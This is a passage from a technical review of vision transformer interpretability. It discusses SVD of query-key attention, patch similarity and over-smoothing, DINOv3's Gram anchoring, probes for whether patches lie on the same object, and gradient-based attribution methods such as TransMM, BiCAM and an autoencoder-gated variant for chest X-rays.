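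DINOv2 also spread its energy over more modes than the supervised model. The stable rank measures this spread as the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. In the two-number example it is 26/25 = 1.04 because one mode holds nearly all the energy, while two equally strong modes would give 2. DINOv2's stable rank was substantially higher than the supervised model's, and in its deeper layers even modes with small singular values carried content. Looking only at a head's strongest few modes would therefore miss more in DINOv2.

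The two models are harder to compare on how closely their query and key directions align. In the main text, Doshi and colleagues describe the supervised model's modes as nearly symmetric, but in a figure caption they report many negative cosines for it. They also report there that both models start with high alignment and lose it with depth, which agrees with Pan and colleagues.

The study sorts heads by whether they match content with content, content with position, or position with position. In DINOv2, content–content modes pair an ear with a snout or an eye with a head. Content–position modes pair a place with an object part, such as the left of the image with a face. Position–position modes pair top with bottom, or stripes with stripes, regardless of what the photo shows. Doshi and colleagues plotted all modes in a triangle with corners for content, position and the mean. Most lay near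 a corner, and this tendency was slightly stronger in DINOv2.

It is less clear how firmly this establishes types of head. In their appendix, Doshi and colleagues write that the specialisation appears in individual modes rather than in whole heads, because modes within one head often differ. The scaling also matters, because they first divide each mode's energy by the head's total for the same combination. A mode with 40% of a head's position–position energy and 2% of its content–content energy would then count as mainly positional, even if the head had 100 times more content–content energy overall. In that case, content would contribute five times as much energy to the mode as position.

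**Spatial layout.** Doshi and colleagues projected the position parts of all patches onto their three main directions of variation. In DINOv2, the patches formed a nearly flat sheet in every layer, with neighbours in the image still next to each other. In the supervised ViT, the sheet had collapsed almost to a line by layer 5, which put patches from distant parts of the image close together. Some position information remained, since the projection leaves out smaller directions of variation and the probes could still read some position from the supervised model's deeper layers.

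The content parts also changed more from layer to layer in DINOv2, while in the supervised model they stayed highly correlated between early and late layers. Doshi and colleagues believe that a stable layout combined with changing content explains why DINOv2 recognises objects better from the arrangement of their parts. They didn't test this by disturbing the layout to see whether this ability suffers. The two models also differ in patch size, registers and training images, so comparing them can't show that self-supervision caused the difference.

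### What the scores leave out

SVD describes the attention scores before the softmax, and the softmax can cancel even a large contribution to them. If every key token has the same component along a mode's v, the mode adds the same amount to each score in a row, so it doesn't change the attention weights, however large σ is. Energies and averages weighted by singular values can therefore overstate a mode's effect on attention.

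Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, tried to correct for this by multiplying each singular value by a measure of how much real tokens vary along u and v, which gave each mode an importance score. In each head of a ViT-B/16, they removed the lowest-scoring modes that together made up 10% of the total score, then measured the model's accuracy on ImageNet without retraining it.

| Layers changed (counting from 0) | Accuracy (%) | Computation saved (%) |
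|---|---|---|
| None | 81.08 | 0 |
| 0–2 | 77.22 | 2.47 |
| 3–5 | 77.92 | 1.09 |
| 6–8 | 77.94 | 0.76 |
| 9–11 | 71.63 | 0.62 |
| All | 47.89 | 4.94 |

The saving grows with the number of modes removed, so the last three layers lost far fewer modes than the first three, yet accuracy fell much further. Modes that look unimportant evidently matter in combination, so a few interpretable modes can't account for a head. In layers 6–8, ranking modes by singular value alone gave 77.84% accuracy instead of 77.94%, so the correction made little difference for this model.

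The importance score is also zero for a mode when all queries have the same component along u but the keys vary along v, even though the mode steers every patch towards the same few keys. Removing such modes may account for some of the lost accuracy.

In models that rotate queries and keys according to position, W alone doesn't determine the score. Sanyal and colleagues point out that the effective matrix also depends on the distance between the two tokens, so the modes of W are only an approximation.

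Like the attention maps, the analysis leaves out the value vectors. A head can select a patch by position alone, such as the patch directly above, and still copy that patch's content. The three types of head therefore describe how patches match, not what they exchange, although Doshi and colleagues often describe them in terms of exchange. Pan and colleagues leave the value matrix to future work.

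Neither of these studies changes a mode and reruns the model, so neither shows an effect on attention or on the predicted class. Sanyal and colleagues measure predictions, but they remove many modes at once without examining what any of them represents. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test, on language models only, in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They looked for directions that distinguish query-key pairs that share a chosen feature from pairs that don't. In Llama 3.1-8B, they then swapped the keys of two words, such as a fruit and an animal, along those directions. Much of the attention moved from one word to the other, far more than when they used random directions. Some of it stayed, which suggests the head also uses features they had not found.

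## Do patch representations group by object?

An attention head compares two patches through its learned queries and keys, but researchers can also compare the patches' vectors directly. If the vector for a dog's ear is closer to the vector for its tail than to the one for the sofa behind it, the vectors alone partly group the photo's patches by object. How well they do this depends on the model, the layer and the comparison method.

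### Cosine similarity and the Gram matrix

The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their norms:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Patches with vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) have a similarity of 0. Making a vector longer without changing its direction doesn't affect the similarity.

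Dividing each of the 196 patch vectors by its norm and stacking the results as rows gives a matrix X. The Gram matrix X Xᵀ contains the cosine similarity of every pair of patches. One row, laid over the photo, gives a similarity map for one patch. *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) shows such maps for DINOv3, in which the brightest patches tended to lie on the same object as the chosen one. Unlike an attention map, a similarity map can contain negative values, and the model never computes it.

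Any component that all patches share raises the cosine similarity between every pair. For example, adding (10, 10) to the perpendicular vectors (3, 4) and (−4, 3) gives (13, 14) and (6, 13), which raises their similarity from 0 to 0.95. The difference between the two vectors is unchanged, and a later layer can still subtract the shared component. A high average similarity is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost the differences between its patches.

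### Do patches grow alike with depth?

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Vision Transformers with Patch Diversification*, averaged the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of patches in 10,000 ImageNet images. In a supervised DeiT-Base with 24 layers, the average rose with depth and exceeded 0.7 after the last layer. Researchers call this increase in similarity over-smoothing. The average showed no clear rise in a convolutional network.

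Gong and colleagues suspected that similarity between patch representations keeps deeper models from improving. DeiT-Base scored 82.1% on ImageNet with 12 layers and also with 24. When they added three training objectives that reduce this similarity, the scores rose to 82.9% with 12 layers and 83.3% with 24. One objective also trains every patch to predict a class label, so the gain may not come entirely from the lower similarity.

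Attention itself may make patch representations more alike, because a head's output is an average with positive weights, and averaging reduces differences. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) showed in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* that attention amounts to a low-pass filter, which preserves what patches have in common and weakens what varies between them. They argue that too much of this filtering in a deep model leaves only the common part.

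The residual stream complicates this argument, because each layer adds the average to the old vector instead of replacing it. Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, studied a simplified layer without MLPs or normalisation:

X′ = X + A X H

Here X holds the patch vectors, A the attention weights and H the product of the value and output matrices. Suppose there are two patches, each described by a single number, so H is also a single number, h. If the attention matrix is [[0.6, 0.4], [0.2, 0.8]], averaging leaves a value that both patches share unchanged and shrinks the difference between them to 0.4 of its size. Because the layer adds AXH to X, it multiplies the shared part by 1 + h and the difference by 1 + 0.4h. If h is 0.5, the factors are 1.5 and 1.2, and the shared part gradually comes to dominate. If h is −0.5, they are 0.5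 and 0.8, and the difference comes to dominate. Whether patches become more alike therefore depends on the learned weights as well as the averaging.

Dovonon and colleagues also measured whether the patch vectors in real models become equal, whether the angles between them shrink to zero, and whether the vectors end up spread along a single direction. The four supervised models they tested on ImageNet moved towards over-smoothing with depth, although the 12-layer ones kept a fairly wide spread of directions. A small vision transformer for CIFAR images moved away from it.

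The training objective also affects how similar patches are to each other. *A Study on Transformer Configuration and Training Objective* (2022) compared supervised and MAE versions of the same 48-layer model. Patch similarity generally rose with depth in the supervised version and stayed constant in the MAE version. This fits the finding that MAE's attention varies more between starting patches, though it doesn't show which causes the other.

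### How DINOv3 repaired its patch similarities

Patch vectors can also become less distinct during training. *DINOv3* (2025) reports this for a 40-layer vision transformer with 6.7 billion parameters. A linear classifier on the model's class token kept improving as the model trained, but one that labelled pixels from the patch vectors got worse after about 200,000 steps and eventually did worse than it had early in training.

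The similarity maps changed over the same period. At 200,000 steps they were smooth and confined to the area around the chosen patch, but by 600,000 many unrelated patches were also highly similar to it. The model had registers and its patch norms stayed stable, so high-norm tokens were not the cause. However, the similarity between the patches and the class token rose, which suggests that the patches were taking on more information about the whole image.

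The remedy, Gram anchoring, compares the model in training (the student) with a much earlier copy of itself, the Gram teacher:

L = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

X_S and X_G hold the normalised patch vectors of the student and the Gram teacher, and the squared double bars denote the sum of the squared entries of the difference. If the similarity of two patches is 0.9 in the student and 0.5 in the teacher, the pair adds 2 × 0.4² = 0.32, since it appears twice in the matrix. The loss depends only on the similarities between patches, so the student's patch vectors can change without affecting it, for example by all rotating together.

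The developers switched this loss on only after a million training steps, and pixel labelling improved within the next 10,000 steps. In a second version, they gave the teacher images at twice the resolution and shrank its output to match the student's grid.

| Gram teacher | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Pixel labelling, ADE20K | Depth error, NYU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| From step 200,000 | 88.0 | 53.6 | 0.285 |
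| From step 200,000, double resolution | 88.0 | 55.7 | 0.281 |

The developers changed the patch similarities and the pixel labels improved, which is better evidence that the similarities matter than a correlation would be. Classification accuracy hardly changed, so a model can label whole images about equally well whether its patch similarities are clean or noisy.

However, clean similarity maps don't guarantee that patches keep all their local detail. Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, trained DINO models of four sizes with and without iBOT, an objective used in DINOv2 and DINOv3. In iBOT, the student predicts the teacher's output for hidden patches. In the two smaller sizes, iBOT made it harder to match a patch in a crop to its place in the full image, but a linear probe predicted colour and texture about as well as it did without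 iBOT. In the two larger sizes, matching stayed about the same or improved, but the probe predicted colour and texture less well from the last layer.

Gram anchoring also had uneven effects. With a DINO model as the Gram teacher, matching improved substantially in ViT-B. In ViT-L, colour and texture became easier to read from the deep layers, but matching didn't consistently improve. Weng and colleagues also found that iBOT made the patch vectors less varied at every model size, even where it improved matching. This is another reason not to assume that increasing similarity between patches is harmful in itself.

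### Are similar patches on the same object?

Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023) argued that self-attention groups patches by low-level similarity, such as shared colour, and that this does not reliably pick out objects. The claim is hard to test because patches on one object belong to one class and are usually close together and similar in colour. A model could group them correctly by any of these cues without representing the object.

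*Objects as Addresses* removed most of these cues. It compared pairs of patches on one object with pairs on two objects of the same class in the same photo, such as two zebras, and matched the pairs for distance and direction. The score is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen same-object pair is more similar than a randomly chosen different-object pair, so 0.5 is chance. Without the matching, nearness alone scored 0.79. With it, the cosine similarity of patch vectors scored only 0.55 to 0.63 across eight ViT-B models, even at each model's best layer. Patches on the same object therefore tend to be only slightly more similar than patches on two objects of the same class.

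The best attention-based comparison (of queries, keys, query-key scores or attention weights) in each model scored between 0.62 and 0.81. In some heads, patches of one object attend to a common region, which the study calls their address, and this can separate patches that look different. In DINOv2, the address predicted whether two different body parts, such as a head and a torso, belonged to the same person with an AUC of 0.935, compared with 0.651 for the patch vectors. When identical copies of a zebra were pasted into a photo, each copy got its own address, which moved with the copy.

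Adeli and colleagues compared vision transformers with people. They showed 72 students photos with two dots and asked whether both dots lay on the same object, matching the distances between dots across the two answers. The students were right 90% of the time. A small two-layer network, trained on about 30,000 other dot pairs to answer from the two patch vectors, was right 91.9% of the time with DINOv3's vectors and 70.6% with those of a ViT supervised on ImageNet. These accuracies reflect what a trained network can extract from the vectors, which may be much more than their cosine similarity captures. Still, the models whose patches were more similar within objects than between them predicted the students' reaction times better. Training supervised models to copy the Gram matrix of a self-supervised one also improved the predictions.

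### A probe for "same object"

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, asked whether the vectors contain the answer in a form that a simple formula can read. Object binding is the psychologists' term for joining the features of one object into a whole. Their probe takes the vectors x and y of two patches and computes

P(same object) = σ(x W yᵀ + b)

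where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training on labelled pairs sets the symmetric matrix W and the number b. The formula is called quadratic because it multiplies entries of x by entries of y, just as an attention score does.

A small example shows how W can distinguish objects whose patches have high cosine similarity. Suppose patches of one dog have the vector (3, 1) and patches of another have (3, −1), where the first entry represents "dog" and the second represents which dog. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8. If W gives the first entry no weight and multiplies the product of the second entries by 4, and b is 0, two patches of the same dog get a score of 4 and a probability of 0.98, while patches of different dogs get −4 and 0.02.

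Li and colleagues compared the quadratic probe with several others. A linear probe gives each patch a number and adds the two numbers, which can't work in principle. Its score for a pair of patches from two different dogs is the average of its scores for the two same-dog pairs, so if it classifies both of those as the same object, it does the same for the mixed pair. A diagonal version of the quadratic probe multiplies only matching entries of x and y. Other probes assign each patch to a class or an object and then check whether the assignments agree, though the class version can't separate two dogs. From the middle layers of DINOv2-Large onwards, the full quadratic probe did best.

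On ADE20K photos it reached 90.2% in that model. Always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time, because most pairs of patches lie on different objects. A fairer baseline is one learned threshold on the distance between the two embeddings, which reached 77.2%, higher than MAE's 76.3%.

Li and colleagues also tested cosine similarity and the next layer's attention scores as probes, training only the number b. Both did worse than the quadratic probe. However, the printed formulas for these baselines have a minus sign in front of the similarity, which makes more similar patches less likely to count as the same object. If the code has the same sign, the comparison is unfair to both baselines.

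The results for MAE disagree between studies:

| Model | Quadratic probe, Li and colleagues (%) | Two-dot test, Adeli and colleagues (%) | Patch vectors, *Objects as Addresses* (AUC) | Attention, same study (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Supervised | 84.2 | 70.6–72.2 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| CLIP | 82.9 | not tested | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| MAE | 76.3 | 80.7 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

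MAE comes last with the quadratic probe, but it beats the supervised models in the two-dot test and has the best attention score in the last column. The first column is for large models and the others are for base models, and the images and pairs also differ. One plausible reason for MAE's change in rank is that its vectors need a nonlinear readout, which the two-layer network provides and the quadratic probe doesn't. The claim that MAE lacks object binding therefore holds only for one kind of probe.

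### What the probe responds to

In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) investigated which cues explain the probe's success. They trained quadratic probes on images with two identical coloured blobs, then tested them on versions with each patch rotated or each blob's patches shuffled within the blob. Both changes break the blob's outline but keep its colours. Across models, the probes regularly did better on the intact blobs, so a continuous outline helps. They also did far better than chance on the altered blobs, so proximity and similarity contribute as well. These are the kinds of low-level cue that Mehrani and Tsotsos meant.

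In an October 2026 preprint, Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, tested how the probe's answer changes with distance. For pairs that do lie on the same object, the probability of "same" in DINOv3 fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 for patches more than 15 apart on COCO, a set of everyday photos. A simple curve fits the fall:

P(same | d) = a e^(−d/λ) + c

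Here d is the distance in patches, λ is about 5.5 and c is about 0.43. The part that depends on distance shrinks to 37% of its size every 5.5 patches, and the curve levels off near 0.43. CLIP gave a similar curve. On ADE20K, the fall was nearly the same for small and large objects at equal distances. The probe does worse on large objects because they contain more distant pairs. It was right for 97.5% of same-object pairs on objects of two to four patches, but for only 61.6% on objects of 64 patches or more.

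The probe also confused objects of the same class. It classified pairs from different objects as "different" 12 to 13 percentage points less often when the objects shared a class, even after matching for distance or size. With a threshold on cosine similarity in place of the probe, the gap was only about 5 or 6 points. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' results on a test image containing identical red cars. Their probe distinguished the cars in the middle layers of DINOv2-Large but increasingly grouped them together in later layers.

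The probes' training data could explain the fall with distance, which Singal attributes to the model's vectors because three kinds of probe all showed it. All three were trained on ordinary pairs, in which patches of the same object tend to be close together. Because patch vectors contain information about position, any of these probes could have learned to treat a large distance as evidence against "same object". Training the probes on pairs matched for distance would separate the two explanations. The level of 0.43 is also hard to interpret because Singal doesn't report the corresponding curve for pairs from different objects. If the probe gives distant pairs about 0.43 whether or not they share an object, it doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

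The 90.2% accuracy is for random pairs, many of which are easy. The probe does much worse on pairs where information about the whole object would matter most, such as patches from the two ends of a bus or from two buses side by side.

### Does the model use what the probe finds?

A probe is an extra classifier that researchers train on the model's vectors, using labels that may not have been used to train the model itself. If the probe succeeds, the answer can be computed from the vectors, but the model's later layers may not use that information. In OpenCLIP, for example, later layers seem not to use the information that probes find in high-norm tokens.

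Li and colleagues first tested whether the model uses the same-object signal by comparing the probe's scores in one layer with the attention weights in the next. If attention relied on the signal, the two should be correlated. In the middle layers the correlation was positive but small (r = 0.163 and r = 0.201), so each accounts for about 3% to 4% of the variation in the other. The appendix describes the comparison for an image with two identical cars, so the figures may not be typical. The correlations are also consistent with a model in which attention and the probe both respond to nearness or colour.

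They then multiplied each patch's vector at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large by the probe's matrix W to get what they call its binding vector, and shuffled these binding vectors among the patches of an image. They retrained linear segmentation heads on the altered representations. Semantic segmentation labels each pixel with a class, while instance segmentation also has to separate objects of the same class. Both segmentation scores are mIoU, the average overlap between predicted and true regions, in percent. The last column is DINO's training loss, where lower is better.

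| Binding vectors shuffled | Semantic segmentation | Instance segmentation | DINO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 35.1 | 0.618 |
| Half | 41.0 | 31.4 | 0.659 |
| All | 39.2 | 28.2 | 0.675 |

The instance segmentation score fell by a fifth and the semantic segmentation score by about a ninth, as expected if the binding vectors help separate objects. But the segmentation heads are not part of the original model, so these drops show that the information is useful to a new classifier, not that DINOv2 uses it. The rise in the DINO loss is more relevant, because that loss measures the model on its own training task.

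Even so, the shuffle may have removed more than the same-object signal. The binding vectors may also carry class, colour or position, and the drop in semantic segmentation suggests they carry something of the kind. Shuffling an equally large random part of the vectors would show how much damage any such disturbance does, but Li and colleagues report no such control. They write that they don't establish a causal relationship between binding and performance on later tasks. The test makes it more plausible that the model uses the signal, but it can't separate the effect of losing that signal from the effect of whatever else the shuffle disturbed.

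Tartaglini and Lepori also intervened, but upstream of the probe. They found attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, that attend more strongly between neighbouring patches when an outline continues from one to the next. Replacing the outputs of the five most sensitive heads with their averages often lowered the probe's accuracy more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones. These heads therefore help to produce the signal that the probe reads, but the experiment doesn't show whether anything later in the model depends on that signal.

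*Objects as Addresses* edited the query of a patch on one person in a DINOv2 attention head so that the query's spatial part matched that of a patch on another person. The head's attention moved towards the other person. A random change of the same size, a kind of control that the shuffling test lacks, left the attention largely where it was. Later heads that separate individuals still attended more to the original person, so the edit controlled where one head attends but not which person the rest of the network treats the patch as part of.

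## How is attention linked to a particular prediction?

Attention weights and patch similarities do not show which patches raised a vision transformer's score for "dog", even when the model separates the dog's patches from those of a cat beside it. The classifier scores the classes only at the end, by comparing the final class token with one learned vector per class, so rollout and other maps made from the weights alone are the same for "dog" and "cat". *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of visual explanation methods, also points out that a patch can have a high attention weight without mattering for the prediction.

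### What a gradient adds to a weight

Most attribution methods bring in the class through a gradient. The gradient of a class score y with respect to an attention weight A(i,j) is the rate at which y would rise if that weight grew slightly and the head's other weights stayed the same. Since the head's result for token i is r(i) = Σⱼ A(i,j) v(j), the chain rule gives

∂y/∂A(i,j) = v(j) · ∂y/∂r(i)

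The last factor is the direction in which changing token i's result would raise the score fastest. The gradient is positive if patch j's value vector points that way and negative if it points the opposite way. This direction is different for "dog" and "cat", so the gradient is too. The gradient also depends on the value vectors, the MLPs and all later layers, which maps of the attention weights leave out.

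Multiplying an attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight estimates how much the information passed from patch j to token i in that head contributed to the score. In the last layer of a model that classifies from the class token, this product is zero for every row of the attention matrix except the class token's, because the other rows can't affect the score.

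The gradient estimate describes the effect of small changes in attention, and because the model is nonlinear, it can be wrong for larger ones. It also treats each attention weight as free to change alone, although the softmax lowers the others when one rises. For example, if all the value vectors in a head share a component that favours "dog", that component adds a positive amount to every patch's gradient, even though moving attention from one patch to another would not change the component's effect.

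### Relevance propagation

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, combined the gradient with a second quantity, called relevance. The method gives the chosen class a relevance of 1 and all other classes 0, then passes this amount backwards through the network. Where several inputs add up to an output, each input gets a share in proportion to its contribution:

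R(j) = Σᵢ [x(j) w(j,i) / Σₖ x(k) w(k,i)] R(i)

x(j) is an input, w(j,i) is its weight towards output i, and R(i) is the relevance of that output. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to an output with relevance 1, they receive relevance 0.75 and 0.25. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

This scheme fails in several parts of a transformer. For example, the MLPs usually contain GELU, an activation function that can produce negative values. Inputs that contribute 3, 1 and −2 would get shares of 1.5, 0.5 and −1, so Chefer and colleagues count only the positive contributions, which gives shares of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

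The residual stream adds two vectors that may nearly cancel. If 100 and −99 add up to 1, they receive 100 and −99 times the total relevance. These shares sum correctly but are far too large to be useful. Attention causes a different problem because it multiplies two computed matrices, the weights and the values. For a product such as 2 × 3 = 6, the general form of the rule gives the full relevance to each factor, which doubles the total.

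Chefer and colleagues handle both cases by rescaling the two branches so that they split the incoming relevance in proportion to the absolute size of their original totals. The 100 and −99 become about 0.503 and 0.497. This keeps the numbers stable, but the branch that pulled the output down now has almost as much positive relevance as the branch that pushed it up.

The backward pass eventually assigns a relevance to every entry of every attention matrix. If R_A is that matrix of relevances for one head and ∇A the matrix of gradients, each layer gets the matrix

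Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R_A)⁺

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and ⁺ sets negative results to zero. The identity matrix I stands for the residual stream, as in rollout. The method then multiplies the matrices of all layers, with the last layer on the left, and draws the class token's row of the product over the image.

Most of the dependence on the class seems to come from the gradient. Chefer and colleagues found that relevance propagation without it gave nearly the same map for different classes. On photos with two objects, their combined method produced a separate map for each. Of the older methods they compared, only Grad-CAM, which they had adapted from convolutional networks, produced different maps for the two classes.

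### TransMM

Propagating relevance takes a special rule for every kind of layer. A few months later, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replaced the relevance with the attention weight itself. Each layer now gets

M = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

and a running matrix R, which starts as the identity, changes at each layer according to

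R ← R + M R

The map is the class token's row of the final R. The method needs only the attention matrices and one backward pass for their gradients. Later papers call it TransMM, GenAtt or GAE.

The rule can reverse the order of two patches. In this example, the class token attends to patches A and B through two heads:

| Patch | Weights in the two heads | Gradients | Mean weight | Mean of positive products |
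|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.8 | +1, −0.5 | 0.70 | (0.6 + 0) / 2 = 0.30 |
| B | 0.3, 0.1 | +2, +1 | 0.20 | (0.6 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.35 |

Patch A gets far more attention than patch B in both heads, but in the second head this attention lowers the class score, so the rule counts it as zero. Patch B gets little attention, but the class score rises steeply with it. For another class, the attention weights would be the same but the gradients would differ, so patch A might rank first again.

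To see how the layers combine, suppose the table describes the last layer, and the only non-zero entry of M in the layer before is 0.4, for what patch B took from patch A. The final score for B is 0.35. The score for A is 0.30 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.44, because part of what the class token took from B had come from A.

Multiplying 0.4 by 0.35 counts the class token's later use of patch B twice, because the 0.4 comes from the gradient of the final class score, which already accounts for that use. The result also depends on the scale of the class scores. If the classifier's outputs were all ten times larger, the model would rank the classes the same way, but every gradient would be ten times larger too. Patch A would then score 3 + 3.5 × 4 = 17 against 3.5 for patch B, so its narrow lead would grow to almost five to one.

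This may make little difference in practice. Chefer and colleagues note that weighting by gradients typically makes the accumulated values small. Products of two or more small matrices are even smaller, so the final R is close to the identity plus the sum of the layers' M matrices.

### Adding layers up and skipping the early ones

Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), in *SkipPLUS*, proposed summing attribution maps over layers. Their basic technique, PLUS, cuts the model before a given layer, treats the vectors entering that layer as the input, and runs an attribution method on the rest of the network. It repeats this for every layer and adds up the maps. SkipPLUS adds up only the maps that start in the second half of the model, or six maps for a 12-layer model. Both work with any attribution method, since they need only a network and an input.

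Part of the motive was that one rollout-based method produced maps that were almost entirely zero on a ViT-Base, because it sets negative values to zero in each layer and then multiplies many small numbers. TransMM did not have this problem on any of the models tested.

The other motive was to reduce noise. DecompX, a method from language research that propagates token contributions through to the class score, produced noisy maps when it started from the first layers and much cleaner ones when it started later. Mehri and colleagues couldn't tell in advance which starting layer would be best for a given model, so they summed over many. When they then dropped the early layers one by one, the first and middle layers stood out as starting points.

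SkipPLUS produces cleaner maps, but they can highlight the wrong part of the image. A map that starts at the middle layer scores the vectors entering that layer, and each of these already holds information from all over the image. If the early layers have moved information about a dog into a background patch, the map will highlight the background. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the high-norm tokens appear at layer 6, so a map of the second half of the layers starts just after they form. Some of the noise in the early layers may be real exchange of information between patches that is hard to visualize.

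### Keeping the negative evidence

TransMM removes every negative product, so its map can't show that the cat in a photo lowers the score for "dog". BiCAM, which Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, introduced, keeps the signs. In each of the last eight layers of a 12-layer model, it gives patch j the score

m(j) = Σₕ αₕ(j) (vₕ(j) · gₕ)

where αₕ(j) is a softened version of the class token's attention to patch j in head h, vₕ(j) is the patch's value vector, and gₕ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the head's result for the class token. The scores of the eight layers add up to the map.

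The product in brackets is the gradient of the attention weight, by the chain rule above. Apart from the softening, BiCAM therefore uses the same product as TransMM, but it keeps the signs and uses only the class token's row. In the two-head example, A would get 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and B would get 0.7.

In a photo of an elephant and a zebra, BiCAM marked the elephant as positive and the zebra as negative for the class "tusker", and the reverse for the class "zebra". Su and Luo explain that a negative value means the class score would fall if the model took in slightly more of that patch's information. It doesn't necessarily mean that the score would rise if the patch were missing.

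The softening divides the attention scores by 2 before the softmax, so weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 become about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Su and Luo chose 2 because it gave the best match with labelled objects. However, the gradients come from the model's actual attention, so the map combines them with weights the model never used. The map also leaves out indirect routes because it uses only the class token's row. If the ear patch passes information to the eye patch in one layer and the class token attends to the eye patch in the next, the map credits that information entirely to the eye patch.

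Su and Luo also divide the sum of a map's positive scores by the sum of its negative ones. Three kinds of attack, which alter an image slightly to fool the model, raised this ratio by 0.46 to 0.79 on average. Su and Luo propose using the increase to detect attacks, but they measure it against the clean version of the same image, which a detector in use wouldn't have. They acknowledge that they have not tested the ratio against an attacker who knows about it.

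### Steering the map with a second class

Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, asked why TransMM's users keep only positive gradients. They compared this choice with keeping the signed gradients and with taking absolute values. In the two-head example, the three versions give:

| Gradients | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive only | 0.30 | 0.35 |
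| Signed | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Absolute | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The absolute version couldn't distinguish classes in the paper's pictures, since it shows evidence for and against a class the same way. The signed version worked well on photos with two kinds of object, giving the chosen class positive values and the other negative values. On photos with one object, it failed to cover the object and its maps were hard to interpret.

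Their explanation is that a gradient points along the fastest way to lower the class score, which in a photo of a zebra and an elephant means moving attention from one animal to the other. With a single object, there is no obvious place to move it, and the other 999 classes push the gradient in different directions. This is intuitively plausible, but the formula doesn't seem to support it, because the gradient of one class score contains no term for the other classes. Multiplying across layers may be another cause. The product of two negative values, such as −0.2 and −0.3, is a positive contribution of 0.06, so multiplying signed matrices can turn evidence against a class into evidence for it. BiCAM avoids this by adding across layers instead.

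Cui and colleagues' first remedy was to paste a photo of a zebra next to the image so that attention could also fall on the zebra. The resulting map covers the original object well, but it explains the prediction for the combined image rather than the original.

Their other, more useful remedy is to take the gradient of a comparison between two class scores, such as y₁ − y₂, instead of a single score. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so a patch that supports both classes equally cancels out, leaving only the patches that distinguish them. They mostly used (y₁ − y₂) / y₁, which behaves similarly when y₁ is positive and close to y₂. But class scores can be negative, in which case this version swaps the two classes, so the plain difference is safer.

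In one case, a model had classified a photo labeled "kite" as "bald eagle". The comparison map for these two classes marked the bird's white head, the best-known feature of a bald eagle, as evidence for "kite". Cui and colleagues then looked through the ImageNet training photos and found many bald eagles in the "kite" class. A map of either class alone would show that the head matters, but not which of the two classes it favors. This is a single photo, but the map led to a cause that anyone can check in the data.

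### A correction for chest X-rays

Doctors who use a model on chest X-rays need to know whether it relies on the lungs or on something accidental, such as a marker that one hospital adds to its images. In the TU Wien thesis *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, Šula (2026) tries to make TransMM's maps more faithful by adding information from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a token's vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. For the X-ray model, the dictionary has 49,152 entries, called features, and at most 128 are active for any patch. Each feature is meant to stand for one visual concept.

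Šula gives each patch the score

s = Σₖ f(k) (d(k) · g)

where f(k) is the activation of feature k, d(k) its dictionary vector, and g the gradient of the class score with respect to the patch's vector in the residual stream. Suppose a patch shows a dog's eye and some grass. If the eye feature has activation 2 and gradient 1, and the grass feature has activation 5 and gradient 0.2, the score is 2 + 1 = 3.

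The method normalises each patch's score by subtracting the median score of all patches and dividing by a measure of the scores' spread. In the initial settings, it then converts the normalised score ŝ into a gate, 10^tanh(ŝ/2). The gate is 1 for a patch with the median score, 2.9 for a patch one unit above the median, and 0.35 for a patch one unit below, and it always lies between 0.1 and 10. At a few chosen layers, the method multiplies TransMM's entries for the attention that a patch receives by that patch's gate before they enter the running matrix.

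The features themselves may contribute little. The gradient g is the same for every feature, so the sum can be rearranged as g · Σₖ f(k) d(k), which is the gradient times the vector that the autoencoder reconstructs, apart from a constant part. In the eye-and-grass example, the score of 3 depends only on this total, so any other set of features with the same total would give the same gate. The autoencoders reproduced about 89% to 96% of the variance in the X-ray model's vectors, so multiplying the gradient by the original vector should give similar scores without an autoencoder.

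Šula's control for this shuffles the dictionary so that each activation is paired with the wrong vector, which also ruins the reconstruction. The shuffled version might therefore do worse because the features' meanings matter, or only because the method no longer has a good copy of the patch's vector. Gating with the original vector would separate these two explanations.

### Scoring patches by masking them

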